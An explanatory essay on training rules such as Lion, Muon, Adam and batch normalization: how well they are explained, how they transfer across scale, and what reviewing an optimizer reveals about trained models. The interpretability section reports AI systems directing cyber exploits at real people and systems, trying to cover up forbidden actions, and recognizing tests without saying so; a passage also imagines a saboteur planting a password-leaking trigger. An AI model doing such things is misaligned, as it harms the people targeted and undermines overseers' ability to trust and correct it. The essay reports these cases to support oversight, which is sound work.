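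Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise at Tencent in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, testing 19 other changes in models with 1.2 billion weights against a baseline that already used SwiGLU. They measured average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. With 19 comparisons, the usual 5% significance threshold would produce at least one false success about 62% of the time, so they applied a stricter threshold, which only two changes passed.

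One of the two, HybridNorm, then failed completely at 3 billion weights. In three runs with different random starting points, training collapsed between steps 2,800 and 3,500. HybridNorm rescales the numbers after each feed-forward layer instead of before it, and theorists had shown in 2020 that this placement becomes less stable as networks get deeper. Zhao and colleagues attribute the collapse to this effect. The larger model had 28 layers and the smaller one 24, but the larger model was also wider, and they didn't vary depth alone. The size of the gradients looked normal until just before the collapse, so monitoring it would have given no warning.

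Squared ReLU, which the Primer search discovered, has held up better. It beat the SwiGLU baseline by 0.5 percentage points at 1.2 billion weights, too little to pass the stricter threshold, and by 0.9 points in a single run at 3 billion. All nine changes that completed training at the larger size had effects in the same direction as at the smaller size. But the order of the seven helpful ones changed so much that no one could have picked the best from the smaller test.

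### Can broad testing replace an explanation?

Supporters of short rules can answer that nobody needs to explain a rule that passes enough tests. Testing has an advantage over explanation because a test includes every cause present, even those nobody has thought of. Ordinary tests exposed Turbulent's weakness and the inflated claims about optimizers without a theory of either. Testing may be all engineers need when they can sample the conditions in which they will use a rule, as Google did by trying its scheduling formula on recent workloads.

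Testing a rule at the scale of its intended use is harder when that use takes more computing than any test. The laboratory networks used to select Turbulent had roughly 8,500 weights, while the ImageNet network had about 25 million, some 3,000 times as many. The team could close this gap by training the larger network. But Wen and colleagues' comparison of optimizers, which tuned each one equally, stops at 1.2 billion weights. Moonshot used a modified version of Muon to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights, more than 800 times as many, although it uses only some of them for each token. The comparison covers only a ninefold range of sizes, and reaching a trillion weights would take about three more ninefold increases.

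Wen and colleagues extended the trend only to 7 billion weights, where they predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW. NVIDIA's results at 8 billion weights and above suggest the opposite. The two are not directly comparable, because NVIDIA used far more data per weight and much larger batches. NVIDIA also set learning rates by matching the typical size of the optimizers' updates, a method that Qiu and colleagues consider incorrect for scaling Muon. Still, someone who relied on the fitted curve alone would probably have picked the wrong optimizer for NVIDIA's models.

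Tests also have to measure the right thing, because looking only at the loss can hide most of the damage from a change. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the usual softmax function in the attention layers with a sigmoid, the loss rose by only 2.4%, but accuracy fell by 16 percentage points.

The number of possible tests also grows quickly. Lion's performance depends on batch size, model size, weight decay and the length of the initial period when the learning rate rises. Testing five values of each would take 625 training runs for one optimizer on one data set. An explanation can reduce the number of tests by identifying what to vary. The theory behind HybridNorm's collapse suggests varying depth, so engineers could train narrow networks with many layers, which take much less compute to train than a model with 3 billion weights. Qiu and colleagues' theory suggests varying width. These explanations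 need testing too, and Qiu and colleagues' has been tested only up to 1.4 billion weights.

Watching the final training run can catch some of the remaining failures. HybridNorm's collapse was obvious and came within the first 8% of the planned steps. A rule that merely wastes 5% of the computation is much harder to notice, because companies rarely train their largest model a second time with another rule for comparison.

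## Are rules designed by people any better explained?

People designed most of the rules that train today's networks, and they can't fully explain those either. SwiGLU spread through language models for about six years before the two explanations described earlier appeared. If engineers already use rules they can't fully explain, an unexplained rule from an automated search is nothing new, and machine discovery changes little. The histories of three human-made rules show how far this objection holds.

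### Batch normalization and the reason that failed

Batch normalization is a layer that rescales the numbers passing through a network. For each unit, it takes the outputs for all examples in a batch, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. Outputs of 2, 4, 6 and 8 become about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The layer then multiplies the results by one trained number and adds another, so the network can undo the rescaling if that helps.

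Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced the layer in *Batch Normalization* (2015) and matched the accuracy of a leading image classifier in 7% of the training steps. They explained that they had designed the layer to reduce internal covariate shift, their term for the change in a layer's inputs when training updates the weights of earlier layers.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested this explanation by reintroducing the shift. They trained one image classifier without batch normalization, one with it, and one with random noise added after each batch-normalization layer. They randomly changed the average and spread of each unit's noise at every training step, which made the layers' inputs even less stable than in the network without batch normalization. The network with noise still trained almost as well as the one with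 ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the one without it.

However, batch normalization may have reduced the effect of the noise. At each step, the noise shifted the average by the same amount for every example in the batch, and the next batch-normalization layer removes much of such a shared change. The same noise stopped the plain network from training at all. So the experiment shows that a network with batch normalization doesn't need stable inputs, but it doesn't rule out that the layer helps protect against unstable ones.

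The team also used a measurement that avoids this problem, comparing each layer's gradient before and after an update to the layers below it. If batch normalization reduced the shift, the two gradients should have been more alike with it than without it, but they differed about as much or more. In a 25-layer network without activation functions, the update barely changed the gradients of the plain version, while the two gradients were almost unrelated in the batch-normalized version, which still trained far better.

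Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, so that the gradient stays accurate over a longer distance and larger steps are safe. Early in training, the gradient changed almost 100 times less along a step with batch normalization than without it. They also proved a bound for adding one such layer:

(new gradient)² ≤ (γ/σ)² × ((old gradient)² − two terms that are never negative)

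Here σ is the standard deviation of the layer's outputs and γ is the trained multiplier. If σ is 4 and γ is 1, the gradient with respect to those outputs shrinks to a quarter or less. The proof concerns one layer at one moment, so it doesn't show that a whole training run will be faster. Three other ways of rescaling worked about as well as batch normalization, although they made the layers' inputs shift more than in a plain network. The team concluded that batch normalization's success might be "somewhat serendipitous".

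Textbooks have not settled on one explanation for batch normalization. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) prefers smoothing to internal covariate shift but calls the two explanations complementary. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still introduces batch normalization as a remedy for internal covariate shift. Researchers keep adding explanations, such as the limit on a network's capacity in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025).

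*Spectral Flattening Is All Muon Needs* (2026) gives a more usable explanation. A layer's largest safe learning rate is inversely proportional to the top eigenvalue of a matrix computed from its inputs. This is the same curvature limit as in the five-step test. In the later layers of a test network, the eigenvalue grew to about 1,000 without batch normalization but stayed small with it. The explanation also provides a design principle, that any layer which lowers the eigenvalue should permit higher learning rates.

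### Why does Adam beat plain gradient descent?

Adam is the eleven-line AdamW program without the two lines for weight decay. It was published in 2014 with a proof that it converges. In 2018 Sashank Reddi and colleagues found an error in the proof and constructed a simple problem on which Adam never reaches the best answer. Engineers kept using Adam. Its practical behavior "remains poorly understood", according to *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026).

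The main puzzle about Adam is why it outperforms stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which subtracts a running average of the gradients without dividing by their size. To study this, Orvieto and Gower trained over 1,300 language models for *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025). In one comparison, Adam reached a perplexity of 21.9, where lower is better, and SGD reached 53.6. An optimizer that uses only the sign of the running average, much like Lion, reached 23.2. Using only the sign therefore closed 96% of the gap, though Adam needed only three quarters of the training to match the sign-based optimizer.

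That still leaves the question of why ignoring the size helps. The table sets the main proposals against results that Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, and Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, report:

| Proposed cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise with rare, very large gradients | Transformers produce such noise | Adam's lead persists, and even grows, when each step uses all the data and so has no sampling noise |
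| Rare words | With large batches, SGD falls furthest behind on rare words | Adam also leads on DNA, whose four letters are about equally common |
| Attention layers | Their parts learn at different speeds | Replacing attention with convolutions left SGD 10% behind, compared with 8% before |
| Uneven curvature across a transformer's parts | Adam's lead is greatest on artificial problems with uneven curvature | SGD reached a 12% lower loss on one vision transformer |

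The argument about noise continues: *Open Problem* (2026) asks whether AdamW is effective under heavy-tailed noise at all.

Srećković and colleagues looked for conditions in which SGD works. With small batches and careful tuning, it matched Adam, and it did better than Adam on a billion-weight model trained with batches of 16 sequences. This counts against two of the proposals, since small batches are noisier than large ones and contain rare words in the same proportion.

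Their own explanation starts with how often a noisy gradient has the right sign. Suppose a weight's true gradient is 0.1 and the noise from one example has a standard deviation of 1. With one example per batch, the sign is right 54% of the time, so the average movement in the right direction is 8% of a full step. Averaging 100 examples cuts the noise to 0.1, so the sign is right 84% of the time and the average movement rises to 68%. At the same learning rate, SGD's average step is the same length in both cases. Larger batches mean fewer steps for the same amount of data, and only the sign-based optimizer makes up for this by moving farther in the right direction per step on average.

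Zhang and colleagues found the same trend in text, photographs, molecules and DNA. Larger batches always improved Adam's performance relative to SGD's, but the batch size at which Adam overtook SGD depended on the data and the network. In one experiment they changed an older image network, ResNet-50, step by step into the newer ConvNeXt. SGD's loss was 13% lower than Adam's on ResNet-50 and 16% higher on ConvNeXt. Replacing ReLU with GELU was enough to erase SGD's 7% lead.

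In their theory, the distribution of curvature determines whether the better optimizer changes with batch size or stays the same. But they decide which case applies to each network by looking at the result. An engineer can now predict which way a larger batch will shift the comparison, but not which optimizer will win on a new network.

### Muon in one step

Keller Jordan and others built Muon in 2024 during a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.23 minutes with the latest version of Muon, according to the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient*.

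Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix instead of a list. Suppose the running average of the gradients for a layer with four weights is the matrix on the left:

```
| 5  4 |        | 0.5  0.5 |        |  0.5  -0.5 |
| 4  5 |  = 9 * | 0.5  0.5 |  + 1 * | -0.5   0.5 |
```

Any matrix splits into patterns like these, each acting on a separate direction of the input. Their strengths, here 9 and 1, are the matrix's singular values. SGD would move nine times as far along the first pattern as along the second. Lion's sign function would turn all four entries into 1, which is twice the first pattern and none of the second. Muon sets both strengths to 1 and adds the patterns up:

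```
| 1  0 |
| 0  1 |
```

With a learning rate of 0.02, it subtracts 0.02 from the top-left and bottom-right weights and leaves the other two alone.

Splitting a large matrix exactly takes too long, so Muon's designers approximated the split. They divide the matrix by its overall size, which turns the strengths in this example into 0.99 and 0.11. They then apply a formula five times, each time changing every strength *s* to 3.4445*s* − 4.775*s*³ + 2.0315*s*⁵, and the strengths end up at 0.70 and 0.75. Mathematicians at the Flatiron Institute later worked out the best coefficients for each repetition, and the leading contest entries use them.

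### The limit on Muon's weights

A matrix's largest singular value, also called its spectral norm, is the greatest factor by which it can lengthen an input. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* proves that Muon with weight decay λ lowers the loss subject to a limit of 1/λ on this factor. *Muon is a Nuclear Lion King* gives the short argument for the limit. If *r* is the learning rate, each step multiplies the weight matrix by 1 − *r*λ and adds a matrix whose largest singular value is at most *r*. A weight matrix at the limit therefore ends the step with at most

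(1 − *r*λ)/λ + *r* = 1/λ

With λ = 0.1, for example, a layer's matrix can lengthen an input at most tenfold once it settles. The argument comes from the theory of Lion, so a rule found by automated search helped people explain one designed by hand. As with Lion, the argument doesn't show that the limit makes networks better.

Muon also has a derivation, which *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) credits to Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse. Among all updates with a largest singular value of 1, Muon's lowers the loss fastest at the start of the step. In the example, the rate is 9 + 1 = 10, whereas the rate for SGD's update, scaled down to the same largest singular value, is about 9.1. Bernstein and Newhouse published the derivation in 2024 and were among Muon's creators, so some of the theory existed from the beginning.

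Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) tested this account in *Muon is Not That Special*. Their optimizer Kaon keeps the patterns but gives them random strengths, perhaps 0.9 and 0.3 at one step and 0.2 and 0.8 at the next. It performed about as well as Muon in training small language models. Removing only the strongest patterns worked better than SGD but worse than Muon. Equal strengths, which the derivation produces, therefore seem unnecessary. Shumaylov and colleagues attribute Muon's success to step sizes that suit its updates. Their result does not affect the limit of 1/λ, whose proof uses only the size of the update and so would hold for Kaon as well.

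### Balmer's formula

Physics offers an older example of a short formula without an explanation. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found that the wavelengths of hydrogen's four known visible lines fit

wavelength = 364.5 nm × *n*²/(*n*² − 4)

For *n* = 3, this gives 364.5 × 9/5 = 656.1 nm, the red line. The values 4, 5 and 6 give 486.0, 433.9 and 410.1 nm, all within about 0.2 nm of the measured lines, but Balmer did not know why the formula worked.

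Niels Bohr explained Balmer's formula in 1913. In his model, the electron in a hydrogen atom can have only the energies −13.6/*n*² electronvolts, and the atom emits light when the electron drops to a lower level. A drop from *n* = 3 to *n* = 2 releases 1.89 electronvolts, which corresponds to a wavelength of about 656 nm. Bohr calculated the 13.6 from the electron's mass and charge and Planck's constant. Unlike Balmer's formula, his model includes the charge of the nucleus, so it could also predict the light from a different atom. A helium nucleus with a single electron has twice the charge of a hydrogen nucleus, so the same drop produces light with a quarter of the wavelength. Bohr used this to reassign to helium some spectral lines that astronomers had attributed to hydrogen.

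An unexplained formula can therefore be an excellent starting point for a theory. But Balmer's formula gave Bohr a precise target, and hydrogen behaves the same way in every laboratory. One optimizer's advantage over another is often a few percent and can reverse when the batch size or activation function changes, which gives theorists a much less definite target.

### What a human designer adds

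People who design a rule usually have a reason to expect it to work. Ioffe and Szegedy's reason for batch normalization, that it reduces internal covariate shift, was probably wrong, but it was still useful because it gave other researchers something to manipulate and measure. The raw program behind Lion came with no explanation, so its discoverers had to look for one afterwards. This difference is shrinking, since language models now generate an explanation for each change they make, and the comments in VAD-CFR were no worse a guide than internal covariate shift.

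Automated searches leave a better record of failures than human designers do. The searches for Lion scored thousands of programs, and software can keep every result, while people seldom publish what didn't work. Michael Crawshaw, a mathematician quoted by the Simons Foundation, describes ten years of attempts to replace Adam as a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses". But a search log covers only the changes that the search tried, mostly on proxy tasks.

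Other researchers can also question a human designer. Muon's creators can say which ideas they borrowed and what they expected, which helps a theorist decide where to begin. But a designer's answers can be wrong, and Ioffe and Szegedy could have answered questions about batch normalization in 2015 and still have been mistaken about why it worked.

The parity objection is therefore largely correct about individual rules. Lion has a clearer mathematical description than Adam, and DiscoPOP is hardly more mysterious than batch normalization was in 2018. The objection is weaker about the number of rules, because people designed rules slowly enough for others to spend years studying each one.

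### Can explanation keep pace?

Engineers adopt few new rules, and only the rules people use need explaining. Comparing how quickly rules are found with how quickly they are explained therefore exaggerates the problem. A search can produce a new optimizer in days, while it took three years for anyone to refute the original reason for batch normalization and 28 years for Bohr to explain Balmer's formula, but the account of Lion's hidden constraint took only eight months.

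Rules also interact. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with GELU shows that a new activation function can change which optimizer is better. If a laboratory replaced its optimizer, activation function and normalization layer every few months, researchers would have to recheck old explanations as well as find new ones.

AI systems could do some of this work. Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026), in *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, had an AI system write all but one section of their paper. They gave it a research question, reviewed the draft and sent back comments, and repeated this five times in about two months. The system proved theorems about Muon in a simplified regression problem. It also ran a control, which showed that gradient descent with steps the same size as Muon's did not reproduce Muon's behavior. It concluded that equal strengths help when a network must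 keep many patterns active.

In the section they wrote themselves, the three researchers warn of "illusions of understanding" and ask others to check the proofs and the interpretation. Kaon's results give one reason to check, because they suggest that the strengths need not be equal, although they fit the weaker claim that many patterns must stay active. Another reason is that the AI-written paper found Muon better than AdamW on a small language model and worse on a small vision model, while *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, which compared training times, found the opposite.

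Explanations may no longer take long to produce. Between May and September 2026, at least seven works offered an explanation of Muon. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) argues that Muon's steps avoid directions of high curvature. *Spectral Allocation* (2026) addresses the same question but uses Scion, an improved variant, instead of the original Muon, so the works don't all explain quite the same rule.

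*Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima* (2026) predicts that Muon should lose its advantage late in training, when noise dominates a matrix's gradient, and that switching that matrix to SGD with momentum and a suitable learning rate should remove some useless fluctuation. An AI system could test this at many model sizes without waiting for a person to become interested in it.

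## What does reading a rule tell a reviewer about the models it trains?

Most explanations of Muon concern how quickly it lowers the loss. An engineer who must approve an optimizer before a company trains its next model needs to know more than that, because people will use the model rather than the optimizer. People who give the "few lines of code" reply would say this reviewer is in a good position, and they are right about the rule itself.

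### What six lines can hide

A reviewer can see from Lion's six assignments that the rule uses only weights, gradients, settings and its own running average, and that no step changes a weight *w* by more than the learning rate times 1 + λ|*w*|. The reviewer can also delete a line and train again. Other laboratories can run the same program on their own data, and mathematicians can prove facts about it, such as the limit of 1/λ.

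The program is also too small to hide much. Suppose a saboteur wanted the finished model to leak passwords whenever it read a certain phrase. Lion's code doesn't contain the phrase, and it never receives the training text, only gradients. The program takes up about 200 bytes, while a trillion weights at two bytes each take up ten billion times as much. The reviewer still has to check that functions such as *interp* do what their names suggest, which is an ordinary software security task.

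### How well researchers can read weights

Anthropic's interpretability team long had a similar aim for trained networks, which was to break them into understandable components and describe how these interact. Over the past year the team has moved away from that aim, towards work that could help AI safety at once or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey (2026) explains why in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the output miss more. Another is that the team has to investigate incidents in which Claude and other systems directed cyber exploits at real people and systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

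One of the newer tools translates activations, the numbers that a network's layers produce for a particular input, into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together, one to describe the activations in words and the other to reconstruct them from the description alone. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model had recognized a test without mentioning it. The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful description, so the team confirmed its findings by other methods. Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. These tools also describe what happens on a given input, so a reviewer has to think of the right inputs to try.

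Cammarata (2026) is more optimistic about the network's own parts, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable as they are. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative outputs, counted separately) had one main function, and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that neurons in SwiGLU layers are predictable and easy to describe briefly.

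Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, cites two skeptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings are understood. Hilton's percentage and Cammarata's measure different things, since someone can know what a neuron responds to without knowing how millions of them produce an answer. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million of these neurons, so even if only 2% to 4% of the poles are unexplained, that is still roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles. If Cammarata is right, though, weights will become much easier to review, and the advantage of short rules will shrink.

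### A language model in 200 lines

For now, a short rule is far easier to review than the weights, but it is a poor substitute for them. The one-line loss for next-word prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word. The rest of the training code can be short too. Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) trains a small transformer and generates text with it in 200 lines of plain Python. Those lines include the network, the calculation of gradients and the Adam optimizer, and Karpathy describes everything else as "just efficiency".

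The program learns from a file of 32,000 names, one character at a time, and then invents new ones. Someone can work out a good deal about the model without running anything. It chooses among 27 symbols, the 26 letters and a marker for the edge of a name. Before training, it gives them all about the same probability, so its loss should be log 27, or about 3.3. The layer sizes determine the number of weights:

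| Part of the network | Weights |
|---|---|
| A list of 16 numbers for each of 27 symbols | 432 |
| A list of 16 numbers for each of 16 positions | 256 |
| Four 16 × 16 attention matrices | 1,024 |
| Two feed-forward matrices, 16 × 64 and 64 × 16 | 2,048 |
| Output matrix, 16 × 27 | 432 |
| Total | 4,192 |

The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026) gives the same total and the same starting loss. After 1,000 steps the loss is about 2.37, so the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 11 equally likely symbols. A reader couldn't work out 2.37 from the 200 lines alone, because it also depends on the names in the training data. With a file of place names, the same program would train a model that generates new place names.

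Losses for later training, such as DPO, also fit on one line. None of these formulas has a term for break-ins or cover-ups, the behaviors that Lindsey's team is investigating in trained models.

### Does the optimizer only affect the speed?

Supporters of the reply can argue that a model's behavior comes from its data. If all good optimizers produced the same model and differed only in speed, a reviewer could approve the optimizer for its speed and examine the data separately.

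Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) reject that assumption in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*. They trace it to convex optimization, where the loss is shaped like a single bowl and every successful optimizer ends up at the bottom. A neural network's loss has many low points, and different optimizers take different paths and end up at different points.

A model with two weights is enough to show the effect. Let its output be *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and train it from zero on a single example, the input (1, 2) with the correct output 5. The gradient for *w*₂ is always twice the gradient for *w*₁. Gradient descent therefore moves *w*₂ twice as far, whereas Lion and Adam move both weights equally. With small enough steps, this gives:

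| Optimizer | Final weights | Output for (1, 2) | Output for (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 and 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Lion or Adam | 1.67 and 1.67 | 5 | 5 |

Both models fit the training data perfectly but give different answers for the new input. The single example doesn't determine which answer is right, so the optimizer determines which one the trained model gives.

Pascanu and colleagues tested the idea on small networks that learned to recognize handwritten digits in three stages, with the pixels shuffled differently each time. They compared SGD and AdamW, which treat every weight separately, with Shampoo, which accounts for how the gradients of different weights are related. They tuned each optimizer, started all three from the same weights and repeated the comparison ten times. Shampoo had the best average accuracy over the three stages because it forgot less of the earlier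 ones.

In a second test, the network was trained on the digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. After training with Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair, even with a lower learning rate. With Shampoo, it kept some of its accuracy on the earlier pairs.

Their third example shows that the text of a rule sometimes reveals what kind of network will result. Suppose an optimizer multiplies each update by the size of the weight. A weight of 0.01 then moves a hundred times more slowly than a weight of 1 with the same gradient, so weights near zero tend to stay there. An earlier method, Power-propagation, achieved a similar effect by rewriting the weights, and engineers could then delete many of them with little loss of accuracy. A reviewer could see this tendency in the code but would have to train a network to learn how many weights are safe to delete.

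Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method. They also concede that changing the network's design might achieve whatever changing the optimizer can. That matters to someone deciding which to change, but a reviewer of an optimizer still has to ask what it does to the model.

### Which clue does the model use?

Muon moves the weights equally far along strong and weak patterns in the gradient, so a careful reader could predict that it learns weak patterns sooner than SGD does. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, prove a version of this for simple linear networks, where gradient descent learns the patterns one after another, strongest first, while a simplified Muon learns them all at the same rate.

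They then trained image classifiers on images that each showed a handwritten digit and one bright pixel, whose position also identified the digit. To find out which of these two clues a network had learned to use, they tested it on images in which the clues disagreed. The network trained with SGD followed the digit more often, and the one trained with Muon followed the pixel more often, although both had seen the same data.

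A hospital's scanner can leave a similar mark on its images, and a classifier that relies on the mark will fail at other hospitals. SGD is not always the safer choice. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, it became the stronger clue and the result reversed. SGD learned the pixel first, and Muon did better on images without it. A reviewer who understood both optimizers perfectly would still need to know how strong the misleading clue is in the data, and often nobody knows that it is there.

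In another experiment, a linear network was trained to translate four numbers from seven input formats into seven output formats, using only 14 of the 49 combinations. SGD and the simplified Muon both fit these 14 perfectly. The network trained with SGD was also correct on the other 35, because it had found a representation that all the formats shared. The network trained with the simplified Muon had memorized the combinations it saw, a difference that was not visible in the training loss.

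### Robustness and forgetting

Muon did better in larger experiments. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, trained two image networks and two language models, then tested them on damaged inputs such as blurred photographs and text with typing errors. They tuned the learning rate separately for each optimizer. Muon had the best average result for all four networks. After further training on sets of instructions, the Muon language models also reached a lower perplexity than the Adam ones.

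Ruan and colleagues connect this to effective rank, which measures how many independent directions a network's activations make substantial use of. In a vision transformer it averaged 6.9 with Muon and 1.9 with Adam, and they regard the higher rank as a sign of richer features. Pascanu and colleagues had argued almost the opposite about Shampoo, that its *lower* effective rank is one reason it forgets less. Yet without their running averages, Shampoo and Muon make the same update. The two studies used very different networks and tasks, which may explain the conflict. A reviewer cannot tell from the code alone whether such an update will raise or lower the effective rank, or which would be better.

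Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting on a much larger scale in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, with nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a narrower task, such as mathematics questions, and can erase some of what the model learned before. The team therefore recorded the loss on both the new task and the original kind of text after each run, and compared the best combinations of the two losses that each pretraining optimizer made possible.

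For a model with 60 million weights, Muon was better after pretraining on 2.4 billion tokens. With more data, AdamW was better on both measures, even though Muon still had the lower loss before fine-tuning. On the mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per weight for a model with 30 million weights, but at only 10 for one with 600 million.

Li and colleagues base their explanation on the scores that a model gives to all possible next tokens. Suppose the right token scores 6 and three wrong ones score 1, 2 and 3. The wrong scores average 2 and have a standard deviation of about 0.8, so the right token leads their average by 4, or about 4.9 standard deviations. If the wrong tokens score 0, 2 and 4 instead, the lead is still 4, but that is only about 2.4 standard deviations, and a small disturbance could put a wrong token ahead. The team calls this measure the margin-to-spread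 ratio and treats fine-tuning as a disturbance of the scores. In their language models, Muon had the higher ratio with little data, while AdamW had the higher ratio with a lot.

They also prove that plain gradient descent overtakes Muon on this measure as the amount of data grows, though its ratio ends up at most about 18% higher. The proof covers a single training step in a simple memory model and doesn't cover AdamW.

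This is hard to reconcile with Ruan and colleagues' result. Their larger language model had 354 million weights and was trained on at least twice the commonly recommended 20 or so tokens per weight, so Li and colleagues' trend suggests that AdamW should probably have won. The results may differ partly because Ruan and colleagues measured how well the models learned the new task, not how much they forgot. They also prove that Muon reaches larger margins than Adam, but in a different simplified problem and with margins measured only against the strongest wrong answer. Both theorems can be correct, and a reviewer who had read both still wouldn't know which optimizer to approve.

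### Twenty small changes

Laboratories rarely adopt one rule at a time. Two rules interact if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. For example, if one lowers the loss by 0.02 and the other by 0.03, they interact unless they lower it by 0.05 together. Twenty rules form 20 × 19/2 = 190 pairs, any of which could interact.

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent improve the training code of nanochat, a small language model. In each experiment, the agent edited the code and trained the model for up to five minutes. If the result improved, it kept the edit for the next experiment. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* lists some of them, including a missing multiplier in the attention layers, a new schedule for weight decay and different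 averaging constants for AdamW. Applied together to a model with twice as many layers, the improvements cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) describes the improvements as additive, which would mean that they do not interact. But the reported times are for none of the changes and for all of them. They show that the package works on a larger model, which is what matters most to someone who wants to save time, and leave open what each change contributes. The agent's method checks interactions in one direction only. It tests each new edit together with all the earlier ones, but doesn't go back to see whether an early edit still helps after the later ones. It can also miss two edits that help only in combination, because it would reject whichever one it tried first.

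Garry's List reproduces the edits from another run of the same system, and they show where interactions are likely. The agent ran 83 experiments and kept 15 changes. An early change halved the batch size to fit more training steps into the time limit, and later ones raised two learning rates. The best learning rate usually depends on the batch size, so an engineer who restored the larger batches would have to tune the learning rates again. Each of these edits changes a single number, and a reviewer could approve all of them in a minute without noticing the connection.

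Testing every pair of changes would have been feasible. One run without changes, 20 with one change and 190 with two make 211 runs, which would take about 18 hours at five minutes each. Each estimate of an interaction combines four results, which doubles the random error, so running each one four times would be sensible and would take about three days. Testing all 1,048,576 combinations would take ten years.

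Even then, the tests would show only how the changes affect the loss. In Li and colleagues' experiments, an agent that kept whatever lowered the pretraining loss would have chosen Muon at every amount of data, even where AdamW produced the better model for fine-tuning. A reviewer who also cares about forgetting, robustness and misleading clues would have to measure each separately. Two changes that don't interact in their effect on the loss may still interact in their effect on forgetting.

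### What to read and what to test

For an optimizer, the reviewer's questions divide roughly like this:

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| How much memory does it need per weight? | Read the code |
| Does it use anything besides weights, gradients and its settings? | Read the code |
| How far can one step move a weight? | Read the code and do some algebra |
| Is there a limit on the size of the weights? | Prove it from the code, as for Lion |
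| Does it favor networks with many weights near zero? | Form a hypothesis from the code, then train a network |
| Will the model rely on a misleading clue? | Test trained models on data in which the clue is wrong |
| How much will the model forget during fine-tuning? | Fine-tune it and measure the original loss again |
| Do several new rules interact? | Train with each rule alone and with combinations |
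| Will the model behave differently if it recognizes a test? | Examine the trained model, including its activations |

The experiments should compare models that differ only in the rule, with model size and amount of data close to what is intended. As models grew from 30 million to 600 million weights, the data per weight at which AdamW overtook Muon fell by a factor of 32, though the code of both optimizers stayed the same.
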